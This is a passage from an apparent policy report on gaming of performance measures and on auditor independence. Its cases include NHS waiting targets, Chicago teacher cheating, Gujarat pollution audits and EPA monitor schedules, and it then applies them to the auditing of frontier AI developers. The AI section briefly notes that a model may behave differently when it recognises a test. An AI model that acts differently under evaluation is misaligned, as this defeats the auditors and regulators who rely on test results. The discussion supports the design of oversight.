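Patient surveys provide a rough check on the official improvement in A&E waits. In the official figures, the share of patients who spent less than four hours in A&E rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05, an increase of 19 percentage points. The share of surveyed patients who reported this rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, an increase of about 8 points. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that would explain the difference only if their errors had changed between the surveys.

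The targets probably shortened waits substantially, though by less than the government reported. According to OHE, a health economics research organisation, the government tightened the target for planned hospital care in stages, from a maximum wait of 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. But a target cannot supply missing staff or beds. By 2024, the NHS was missing nine of the eleven waiting-time targets in its constitution handbook, and Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) argues for fewer targets, set according to how much care the service can provide.

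### When people report their own results

In Chicago's public schools, teachers and administrators were allowed to "clean" answer sheets before the central office scored them. They could erase stray marks and darken faint answers, which also gave them a chance to change answers. From 1996, they had more reason to change them. The city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and it could close a school that failed to improve and dismiss its staff. Pupils in some grades also needed a minimum score to move up.

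Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, built an algorithm to detect cheating from pupils' test answers. They had every answer from pupils in the third to seventh grades between 1993 and 2000, more than 40,000 classroom-years of data. The algorithm searches for two signs that seldom occur together in classrooms where nobody cheated.

One sign is a large gain in scores that disappears the following year, when the pupils have other teachers. Jacob and Levitt rank each classroom's gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and calculate

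score fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A classroom that ranks in the middle both times gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while one that ranks at 0.95 and then 0.10 gets about 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. Pupils of a talented teacher may also gain a lot in one year, but they should keep more of what they learned.

The other sign is a suspicious pattern of answers. The algorithm combines four measures:

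- how unlikely it is that a block of identical answers arose by chance;
- how closely pupils' answers match across the whole test;
- whether they match far more closely on some questions than on others;
- whether pupils miss easy questions but get hard ones right.

Matching correct answers are suspicious when weak pupils give them to the hardest questions, but not when bright pupils give them to the easy opening questions.

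Either sign can occur by chance. Jacob and Levitt therefore used the rate of large score fluctuations among classrooms with fairly ordinary answers to predict the rate among those with highly suspicious answers. They attributed the excess over that prediction to cheating, which they estimated occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on where they set the cutoffs.

The true rate of cheating was probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered honest answer sheets to test the algorithm, it detected only 4% of cases in which they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class. It detected fewer than 60% even when they corrected six answers for half the class. But it produced few false positives, flagging the classroom only 2% of the time when they simulated a good teacher who raised half the class's scores by six questions.

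In spring 2002, the school system let the researchers check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table gives the average reading gain since the previous year, in the test's standard score units. The citywide average was 14.3.

| Classrooms chosen for the retest | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
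|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Random selection (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Classrooms with suspicious answers lost more than half their gains, while those with large gains and ordinary answers kept theirs. The second row suggests that some teachers cheated to make poor teaching look average, so an inspector who investigated only unusually good results would have missed them.

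Cheating increased after 1996 in classrooms with low-scoring pupils but not in those with high-scoring pupils, who were in little danger of failing. It increased even though the city, which had threatened to replace the staff of elementary schools on probation, did not do so at any of them during the study. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils had more opportunity to cheat, and were about 50% more likely to do so than those who swapped classes.

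City officials in China had a similar opportunity when they reported air pollution. They also had a motive, since the central government made pollution reduction a criterion for promotion, according to Greenstone, He and colleagues in *China's War on Pollution*. In 2014, the government began introducing monitors that reported pollution automatically.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the pollution that 654 stations reported just before and just after automation. The stations were in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association, and the researchers used news reports to date the change in each. The air was unlikely to become much dirtier on exactly those dates, so a sudden jump in reported pollution would suggest a change in reporting.

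After automation, reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, so the old figures had been about 26% below the automatic readings. Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities, which would be hard to explain if the new equipment simply read higher than the old. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, a sign that the old figures had led residents to protect themselves too little.

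### Exemptions and superiors who look away

An experiment with nurses in India shows how officials can defeat a monitoring system even when its measurements are hard to falsify. In a 2003 survey of Rajasthan's Udaipur district, government health centres were closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated a remedy that the district government had introduced with Seva Mandir, a nongovernmental organisation.

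Seva Mandir monitored nurses on Mondays at 33 randomly chosen centres with one nurse each, and 39 similar centres served as a comparison. A smaller trial covered centres with two nurses. Each monitored nurse had to stamp a register three times a day with a locked, password-protected time clock. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for her absences, and would be suspended after a second such month. Field officers made unannounced visits and took dated photographs to see whether the scheme worked.

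The monitoring worked well at first. Between May and October 2006, field officers found the nurse present on 59% of Monday visits to monitored centres and 30% of those to other centres. From November to June, the figure was 43% for both groups. By July 2007, monitored nurses were present on about a quarter of Mondays, less often than unmonitored ones.

The official registers did not record more absences over this period. Instead, nurses reported more broken machines, some of which looked as if they had been thrown at a wall, and claimed more "exempt days", when other duties supposedly kept them away. The number of official meetings had not risen. The extra exemptions were for fieldwork such as surveys, which nobody could easily check. The health officials who supervised the nurses were supposed to verify exempt days, but they let the claims stand and would not share their own lists with the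 researchers.

Seva Mandir sent the district's chief health officer graphs of the rise in exemptions, so the problem was not a lack of information. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that health officials could not easily refuse a scheme that came from the head of the district, but had to face the nurses' complaints about it. Cancelling it openly would have been embarrassing, since it required nurses to turn up only half the time. Granting exemptions let the officials comply on paper. Patients also applied little pressure, and no more of them came to the centres even while nurses' attendance was high.

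J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them. That is a broad rule to draw from one district, and a scheme without exemptions would punish nurses for legitimate work elsewhere. A less drastic remedy would be to have someone outside the health administration check a sample of the exemptions.

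Bevan and Hood suspect a similar reluctance in England. The NHS had many inspectors, but audits of the data behind the ratings were patchy and occasional. They write that cynics could see this as a "Nelson's eye" game, meaning that the government deliberately overlooked the problem. Ministers who had promised shorter waits had little to gain from learning that some of the improvement was false. Bevan and Hood do not prove that ministers avoided the question deliberately, but they point to a Soviet precedent, in which supervisors tolerated or even encouraged gaming by factories because they were judged on the same indicators.

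### What independent measurement can prevent

Taking measurement away from the people being assessed prevents some kinds of gaming but not others. The table includes another kind of gaming that Bevan and Hood describe, the ratchet effect. If this year's results determine next year's target, a manager who expects to stay has a reason not to do too well.

| Mechanism | Example | Does independent measurement prevent it? |
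|---|---|---|
| Altered data | Ambulance times, answer sheets | Yes, if nobody can tamper with the measurement |
| Choosing what counts | Which emergencies are life-threatening | Only if an outsider also applies the definitions |
| Exemptions | Nurses' unverified fieldwork | Only if an outsider also checks the excuses |
| Threshold effects | Moving ambulance depots to reach 75% | No |
| Effort moved to what is measured | Cancelled follow-up eye appointments | No |
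| Ratchet effect | Holding back to keep next year's target low | No |
| Superiors who prefer not to know | Officials who ignored the rise in exemptions | No, if they decide whether to act on the results |

Threshold effects arise because a pass mark rewards only those who cross it. An ambulance trust that just passes at 76% gains nothing from reaching 90%, and may let its performance slip. A peak in A&E departures just before four hours could mean that staff changed the records or that they hurried to treat patients nearing the limit, so clustering around a threshold does not prove fraud.

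Removing one incentive to game can strengthen another. A regulator could base each trust's target on its results from last year, which gives good trusts a reason to keep improving but creates a ratchet effect. Setting a common target instead brings back the threshold effect. Bevan and Hood suggest leaving some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. They also recommend proper data audits and in-person visits. Staff at one Bristol hospital were distressed by what was happening in its children's heart surgery unit, and a visitor might have learned from them about a problem that the statistics alone did not reveal.

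### From clinics and schools to AI developers

Frontier AI developers also produce much of the data by which outsiders judge them, so they can alter results or choose favourable definitions. The rate of cheating in Chicago reflects the pressures and safeguards in one school system, so it does not show how often AI companies do this, and nobody has a comparable estimate for them.

The statistical methods carry over poorly to an industry of a few companies. Jacob and Levitt could recognise an abnormal classroom because they had thousands of normal ones, and Propper and colleagues could use a neighbouring country without the targets as a comparison. A regulator has too few similar AI developers to compare in this way, but it might be able to make comparisons within a single company, because a developer runs many tests on many versions of a model. An auditor with the full logs could check whether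 reported scores bunch just below a danger threshold, or whether the company repeated tests until it got a convenient result.

Retesting is easier to transfer because an outsider can repeat a sample of a developer's tests under controlled conditions, without needing thousands of companies for comparison. The outsider must test the same version of the model with the same tools, or a difference in scores may mean nothing. A retest also cannot correct a mistake that both sides share, as when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

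Automatic monitoring needs something definite to measure. PM10 has an agreed unit, and a machine can record it continuously. Computing power is perhaps the closest equivalent at an AI developer, but no comparable instrument shows whether a model is dangerous.

England's eight-minute ambulance target stayed the same for years, so results from before and after the star ratings could be compared. When a developer changes its tests or danger thresholds between models, however, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the new model is safer or the test is easier. Bevan and Hood want the regulator to keep managers uncertain about the details of measurement, but if developers write the tests and thresholds themselves, the uncertainty falls on the regulator instead. Developers may also face a ratchet effect, because a company that voluntarily adopts a costly safeguard can expect regulators to consider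 making it compulsory.

One advantage of overseeing only a handful of frontier developers is that a regulator could repeat some of the tests at every one of them, not just at those with suspicious results. Chicago had thousands of classrooms, so it needed an algorithm to choose which ones to retest.

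## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator that cannot repeat every test has to rely on auditors. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor and can replace it the following year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, write that in every market they know of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. They tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they assigned and paid the auditors of more than 200 factories and measured what changed.

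### The price of silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) adds a supervisor to principal-agent models. The principal hires the supervisor to watch the agent and report back. In the main example, the agent is a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the parts arrived, while the supervisor, an engineer, inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

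If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, it can get honest reports cheaply. It pays the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and it pays the worker according to the report. The principal then knows as much as if it had inspected the parts itself.

This stops working once the worker and the engineer can make a deal the principal cannot see. A report of fewer faults raises the worker's pay, and the two can share the gain. In Tirole's example, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the principal does better not to hire an engineer. Tirole treats this as an extreme case. If the principal can observe something else that depends on the true quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that and get some honest supervision.

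To keep an auditor honest, a regulator has to make reporting a violation worth more to the auditor than the company would pay to hide it. Suppose the violation carries a fine of 50. If nobody rechecks the auditor's work, the company would pay a bribe of up to 50. Now suppose the regulator orders a back-check, a second and independent measurement, on 20% of audits, and that a back-check always finds the violation. The company would then avoid the fine only 80% of the time, so it would pay at most 40. The auditor would be caught 20% of the time, so a penalty of 200 would cost it 40 on average, just enough to offset the largest bribe. If the regulator back-checks half of all audits, a penalty of 50 is enough.

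In general, the auditor has no reason to accept a bribe if

*r* + *b* × *L* ≥ (1 − *b*) × *F*,

where *r* is any reward for reporting the violation, *b* is the back-check rate, *L* is what the auditor loses if exposed, and *F* is the company's fine. A heavier fine makes the auditor easier to corrupt, because it raises what the company will pay, unless the regulator also raises *b*, *L* or *r*. The reward is the riskiest of these to raise. An auditor who earns a bonus for each violation has a reason to invent some, so it is safer to reward agreement with the back-check.

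Tirole expects most hidden payments to take forms other than money. A company that hires its own auditor can offer such rewards openly, as next year's contract or a consulting job. Tirole also argues that long relationships make these deals easier to enforce, which he sees as one reason why organisations use outside consultants and why civil servants move between posts. This is also the usual argument for making companies change auditors every few years.

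### Gujarat's audits before the reform

Gujarat had about 20,000 regulated plants and some of the most polluted rivers in India. In 1996 its High Court decided that government inspections were not controlling the pollution and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the water and air, and send its report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

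The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with suitable degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and its reports on other plants could become void.

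By the time Duflo and colleagues began their study, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. The regulator barely reviewed them. An industry group had sued to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports, but it lost. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (close to $500 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently kept their costs down by not taking all the measurements.

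### What the reform changed

The study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit from a private firm. The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued under the existing rules.

| | Ordinary plants | Reformed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
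| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None until a comparison sample late in the second year | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. The colleges held a different class of certificate and could never audit these plants, so they did not compete with the auditors for business. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not which plants would be checked.

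In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how far their readings differed from the back-checks. They divided each difference by the normal spread of readings for that pollutant, so that differences in sulphur dioxide and suspended solids were on the same scale, and then averaged the results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

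Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some of the ordinary plants, which were still audited under the old system. For particulates, a mixture of soot, dust and droplets, auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but in the back-checks 59% were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where only 19% of back-checks fell. If plants had clustered there because they were complying at the lowest cost, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

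Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings at ordinary plants met the standard, and auditors falsely reported compliance for another 29%. Under the reform, these false reports fell by about 80%, to between 5% and 6% of readings. Auditors still lied about some readings, putting 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A comparison between different firms could have overstated the reform's effect if better auditors had chosen to work under the new rules. Auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when they worked at a reformed plant. Character or skill can't easily explain why the same firms reported more truthfully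 under the new rules.

### Cleaner plants, but few more compliant ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at every plant they could reach. Plants under the reform had cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell more, by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the way the regulator enforced the limit explains why. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. When they found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. A plant slightly over the limit had little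 to fear from an honest audit, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

The average also depends on a few very high readings at ordinary plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, their estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. Either way, the effect on what the regulator knew is much better established than the effect on pollution. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

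### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the reform's components, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. With 473 plants, separate groups for each component would have been too small to give useful results. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the components would work alone. If a central pool pays a fixed fee but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can shop for a lenient one. Back-checks alone give weak incentives when a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. Random assignment alone fails if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements.

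Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Auditors earned an average of 21,000 rupees more for an audit under the reform than for an ordinary one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly. Such an auditor would have made more money by keeping the higher fee and continuing to make up the readings. They cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

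Two findings suggest that checking mattered in its own right. Reported pollution at reformed plants drifted down through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation exactly when pay for accuracy began. Ordinary plants showed no such jump. After the colleges began surprise visits to ordinary plants, auditors with a recently visited client reported more accurately at other ordinary plants, although the plants still chose and paid them. Neither comparison was part of the randomised design, and the authors describe the second as tentative.

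In response to the evidence, Gujarat's pollution board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, a funder of impact evaluations that supported the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee. The two-year experiment may have been too short to show how such a system decays. Duflo and colleagues point out that, given longer, the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

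### Ratings, factories and accountants

Credit ratings offer something close to a natural experiment on who pays. The big American agencies once sold their ratings to investors, then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compare ratings from the years in the 1970s when Moody's had switched and Standard & Poor's had not. Moody's rated the same bonds more favourably. After Standard & Poor's also switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

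A company that pays for its rating may also share more information, which could justify a higher rating, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite make this explanation less likely. Griffin and Tang studied how two teams at one agency assessed securities built from bundles of debt. They found that the monitoring team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and that the gap between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that the agencies disagreed most about companies that could bring the issuer-paid agency more business.

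Brands that buy from factories abroad often send auditors to check working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill studied thousands of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). The number of violations reported depended partly on the auditors, including their training and whether they already had a relationship with the factory. This supports training and rotating auditors, and it shows that auditors can be lenient even when they don't depend on the client for money.

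Unlike Gujarat's reform, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of Enron, left American companies to hire and pay their own auditors. It put the auditors under a private nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, asked Congress to make companies rotate their auditors, but Congress did not.

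Lamoreaux (2016) tested the effect of inspections by comparing auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, since some countries did not let the board inspect auditors on their territory. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' financial controls after inspectors faulted more of their work on those controls. Neither study was randomised, and countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways. Even so, the studies suggest that a regulator can improve audits by checking the auditor, even when the client still controls the fee.

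Many economists and lawyers would add reputation to the list of safeguards. An auditor with hundreds of clients risks losing all of them if it covers up for one. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, explains that this safeguard can fail if outsiders never discover that the auditor was wrong, or if fees from one client outweigh the auditor's stake in its good name, particularly when much of the money is for consulting. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned millions from consulting for the company. Reputation is likely to be a weaker safeguard still in frontier AI, where an auditor can have only a handful of clients and depend heavily on each.

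### What the AI rules require

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, covers developers from 1 January 2028 if they have revenue above $500 million a year and their models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, an independent third party must examine each developer's model risks and safeguards every year, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and must give the report itself to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general on request.

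The ban on financial interests presumably covers shares and investments but not the audit fee, since otherwise no developer could pay its auditor. If so, the main conflict of interest remains, because the auditor is still paid by the firm it audits. SB 315 also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI auditing has barely begun, so an Illinois auditor could have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a proper audit.

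California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Under AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, auditors must register with the state from 2029 before they sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that state law requires. According to Mondaq's summary, a registered auditor may not take a job if it has any financial, business or employment interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for whatever the audit covers. The state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register, and auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

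SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the Independent Verification Organization, for auditors who show the state that they have expertise in AI risk. These organisations must report each year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives developers a reason to want an audit, but also to shop around for a favourable one, since it will be more useful in court than a critical one.

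Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and is due to open the register of auditors the same year. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on tougher measures, including placing verification organisations inside AI companies.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act is only a proposal. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Each company agrees to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the auditor's reports. According to the National Law Review, the one-page document does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors, require publication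 or give the government any say in the choice of auditor. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month (CNA, 2026).

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Conflicts barred | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | Plant | Plant | More than three years in a row at one plant | Regulator, which could withdraw certificates but barely read the reports |
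| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by lot | Central pool | As before | Engineering colleges, which remeasured 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Financial interests of either side in the other | State officials, who may ask for the report |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Client | Client | Interests that impair objectivity; self-review; recent staff of the client | State agency, which can investigate and strike off |
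| White House Accord | Company | Company | None named | Committee of the company's own board |

Mondaq's summaries mention no role for state agencies in choosing or paying the auditor, and the Illinois summary advises developers to start identifying evaluators themselves. The audited firm therefore controls the appointment under all three sets of AI rules.

California's rules are the most detailed of the three, and they resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. Both systems certify or register auditors, bar certain conflicts and threaten dishonest auditors with removal. Gujarat's rules included these safeguards for more than a decade while its auditors invented readings, largely because nobody remeasured the pollution. California could avoid the same result if its agency regularly uses its power to investigate instead of waiting for complaints. The American accounting studies suggest that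 routine inspection would help.

The comparison with Gujarat has limits. Auditors there sold a cheap, standard service to hundreds of obscure textile plants, and few people outside the industry read their reports. Journalists, rival researchers and probably litigants would read an audit of OpenAI or Google, and they might notice an implausible finding. But they could check only what the auditor published, and neither the Accord nor SB 315 requires a company to publish the full report.

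### Pooled funding

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes to cut the financial tie between developers and their assessors. The leading developers would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie say these amounts are in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies.

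An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set eligibility rules, rotate assessors off a company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial funding.

Under this plan, an assessor who criticises one developer would not lose that developer's fee. But the fund would still depend on the companies as long as contributions were voluntary. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the money, one that disliked its assessment could cut the budget by 20% by leaving, and the fund's managers would know this. A compulsory levy would remove this threat. The government would then have to decide who runs the fund, which companies must pay and how much, so the plan would need legislation.

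Pooling the money does not remove an auditor's other reasons to please the firms it audits. Unless developers had a duty to provide access, an evaluator on a fixed fee from a central fund would still need their cooperation to see the next model, and might soften its criticism to keep it. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that assessors may later join a company they have assessed, and that those who come from AI companies may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. California's 12-month rule restricts people who move from the client to the auditor but, at least as Mondaq describes it, not those who move from the auditor to the client.

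### Random assignment when few auditors are competent

Random assignment removes the reward for leniency. Suppose four qualified auditors share the work of auditing five developers. If the developers choose, an auditor who reports a serious failure may lose a fifth of the market, and the others may become more lenient to avoid the same loss. If a public body instead assigns auditors by lot, each auditor can expect the same amount of work whatever it reported last year.

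The most serious objection to assigning AI auditors by lottery is that too few people can do the job. In the experiment's first year, Gujarat had 42 private audit firms for its 473 plants, and their main task was to take standard samples and send them to a laboratory. AI auditing has a few hundred specialists, and their skills differ. One organisation may be good at testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack but have no experience of biological risks or corporate governance. If a lottery assigned that organisation to examine a company's biological safeguards, the audit would be independent but of little value.

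The regulator can partly solve this problem by drawing lots only among auditors who have shown competence in the relevant field. It could use California's criteria for verification organisations to list eligible auditors. Langenbucher recommends accreditation modelled on the European Union's notified bodies, organisations that governments authorise to assess products against EU rules. The regulator would have to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest from each draw, which might leave only one or two candidates in a field this small. For example, it would presumably exclude Accenture from any draw to audit Anthropic, its business partner.

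A developer might reasonably ask to reject an auditor that also works for a competitor or has poor security. But if it can reject one name from a list of three every year without giving reasons, it can remove the strictest each time, and auditors will again benefit from a reputation for leniency. Someone other than the developer should decide whether each objection is justified.

Changing auditors every year would also waste scarce expertise, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem in financial auditing and suggest that multi-year assignments may work better there. A fixed term of, say, three years that the developer could neither shorten nor renew would protect the auditor from early dismissal and remove its incentive to please the developer in the hope of renewal. The disadvantage is that a poorly matched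 auditor would also stay for the full three years.

Duflo and colleagues also conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets do not keep reporting reliably honest without oversight. Reputation should work better in these markets, because an auditor with few competitors has more to lose from a scandal than one firm among dozens. But three large agencies dominated credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, and their reputations did not prevent them from giving high ratings to securities that soon collapsed.

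Back-checks need far fewer specialists than a full system of random assignment. If a yearly audit takes ten specialists, a second team that repeats a randomly chosen fifth of the tests might need two, so back-checking five developers would take ten. Each developer could keep its current auditor, and the auditor would know that the second team might repeat any of its tests.

The second team would need the same access as the first. It should not be a firm whose own work the first auditor will check next year, because each would then have a reason to go easy on the other. Gujarat avoided this by using colleges that could never compete for the same audits. In AI, university laboratories and the government institutes that already test models are probably best placed to provide the second team, as long as developers do not fund them.

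## When audits happen and whether they can be anticipated

Auditors in the Gujarat experiment did not know which of their readings the engineering colleges would recheck, so they had a reason to take care with all of them. A regulator can create the same uncertainty for the companies it audits. It can also announce the date of every visit, inspect wherever it suspects a problem, or install a continuous meter.

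Suppose a factory saves 10 for each day it leaves its filter off, and pays a fine of 100 if an inspector catches it. The inspector can make one visit every six days and never misses a violation. If the factory knows the date, it runs the filter that day and saves 10 on each of the other five, and the inspector sees a clean factory every time. Now suppose the inspector rolls a die each morning and visits only on a six, which averages the same number of visits. The expected fine for leaving the filter off is then about 17 each day, more than the 10 saved, so the factory keeps the filter on.

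Under the fixed schedule, a bigger fine would not deter violations on the five days out of six without an audit. The firm knows the dates, so its expected fine on those days is zero, however large the fine is.

| Design | What the company can predict | What the regulator learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | The date | Conduct on that day, and anything that leaves a lasting trace | The company can prepare |
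| Random | Only the odds | How common violations are across all companies | Many visits go to companies with little to find |
| Targeted on suspicion | That looking suspicious attracts inspectors | Where the worst violations are, if the suspicions are sound | Little information about everyone else |
| Continuous | That the meter is always on | Conduct at all times, as far as the meter can measure it | Cost, and the risk that the company controls the meter |

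### Cleaner air every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses local monitors to judge whether each county meets national limits on particulates. Most of these monitors collect particles on filters that staff gather and analyse, so running one every day is expensive. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily monitoring and $21,000 with monitoring every sixth day. The agency lets many sites use the cheaper schedule, and it publishes the dates before the year begins.

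Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to track pollution on the days between monitoring days. The data cover 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Little else in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so a regular dip in pollution on monitoring days would suggest that the schedule caused it.

Around sites that took readings every six days, satellites detected 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The dip did not appear around sites that took readings every day. It was also absent around more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but had no legal limit to meet. When a monitor closed, the dip around it disappeared.

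The difference averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when the previous month's fine-particle reading had been above the annual limit and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. After monitors closed, pollution rose on former monitoring days and changed little on other days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back briefly on monitoring days instead of moving the same pollution to other days.

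Counties had strong reasons to want clean readings, because failing the standard brings tighter rules for local factories and can cost an area its federal highway money. Zou doubts that factories coordinated the dips on their own, because they seldom have last month's readings available, while local governments do. Those governments also issue "Action Day" warnings, asking residents to drive less and save energy. About 100 of the 6,232 warnings appear to have been timed to fall on monitoring days. This is evidence of official involvement, though so few warnings probably explain only a small part of the dips.

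At sites monitored every third day, the difference was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Doubling the frequency may therefore remove much of the gaming even if everyone still knows the dates. However, Zou found a significant response at three-day sites that were far from any daily monitor.

Continuous monitoring would remove the gaps, as long as the monitor stays on. In the United States, local governments often run the monitors that the EPA uses to judge them. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert based on its forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. They consider satellites and estimates of missing readings as possible deterrents, since a county gains less by switching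 off a monitor if the regulator can estimate what it would have recorded.

### Announced audits of Indonesian roads

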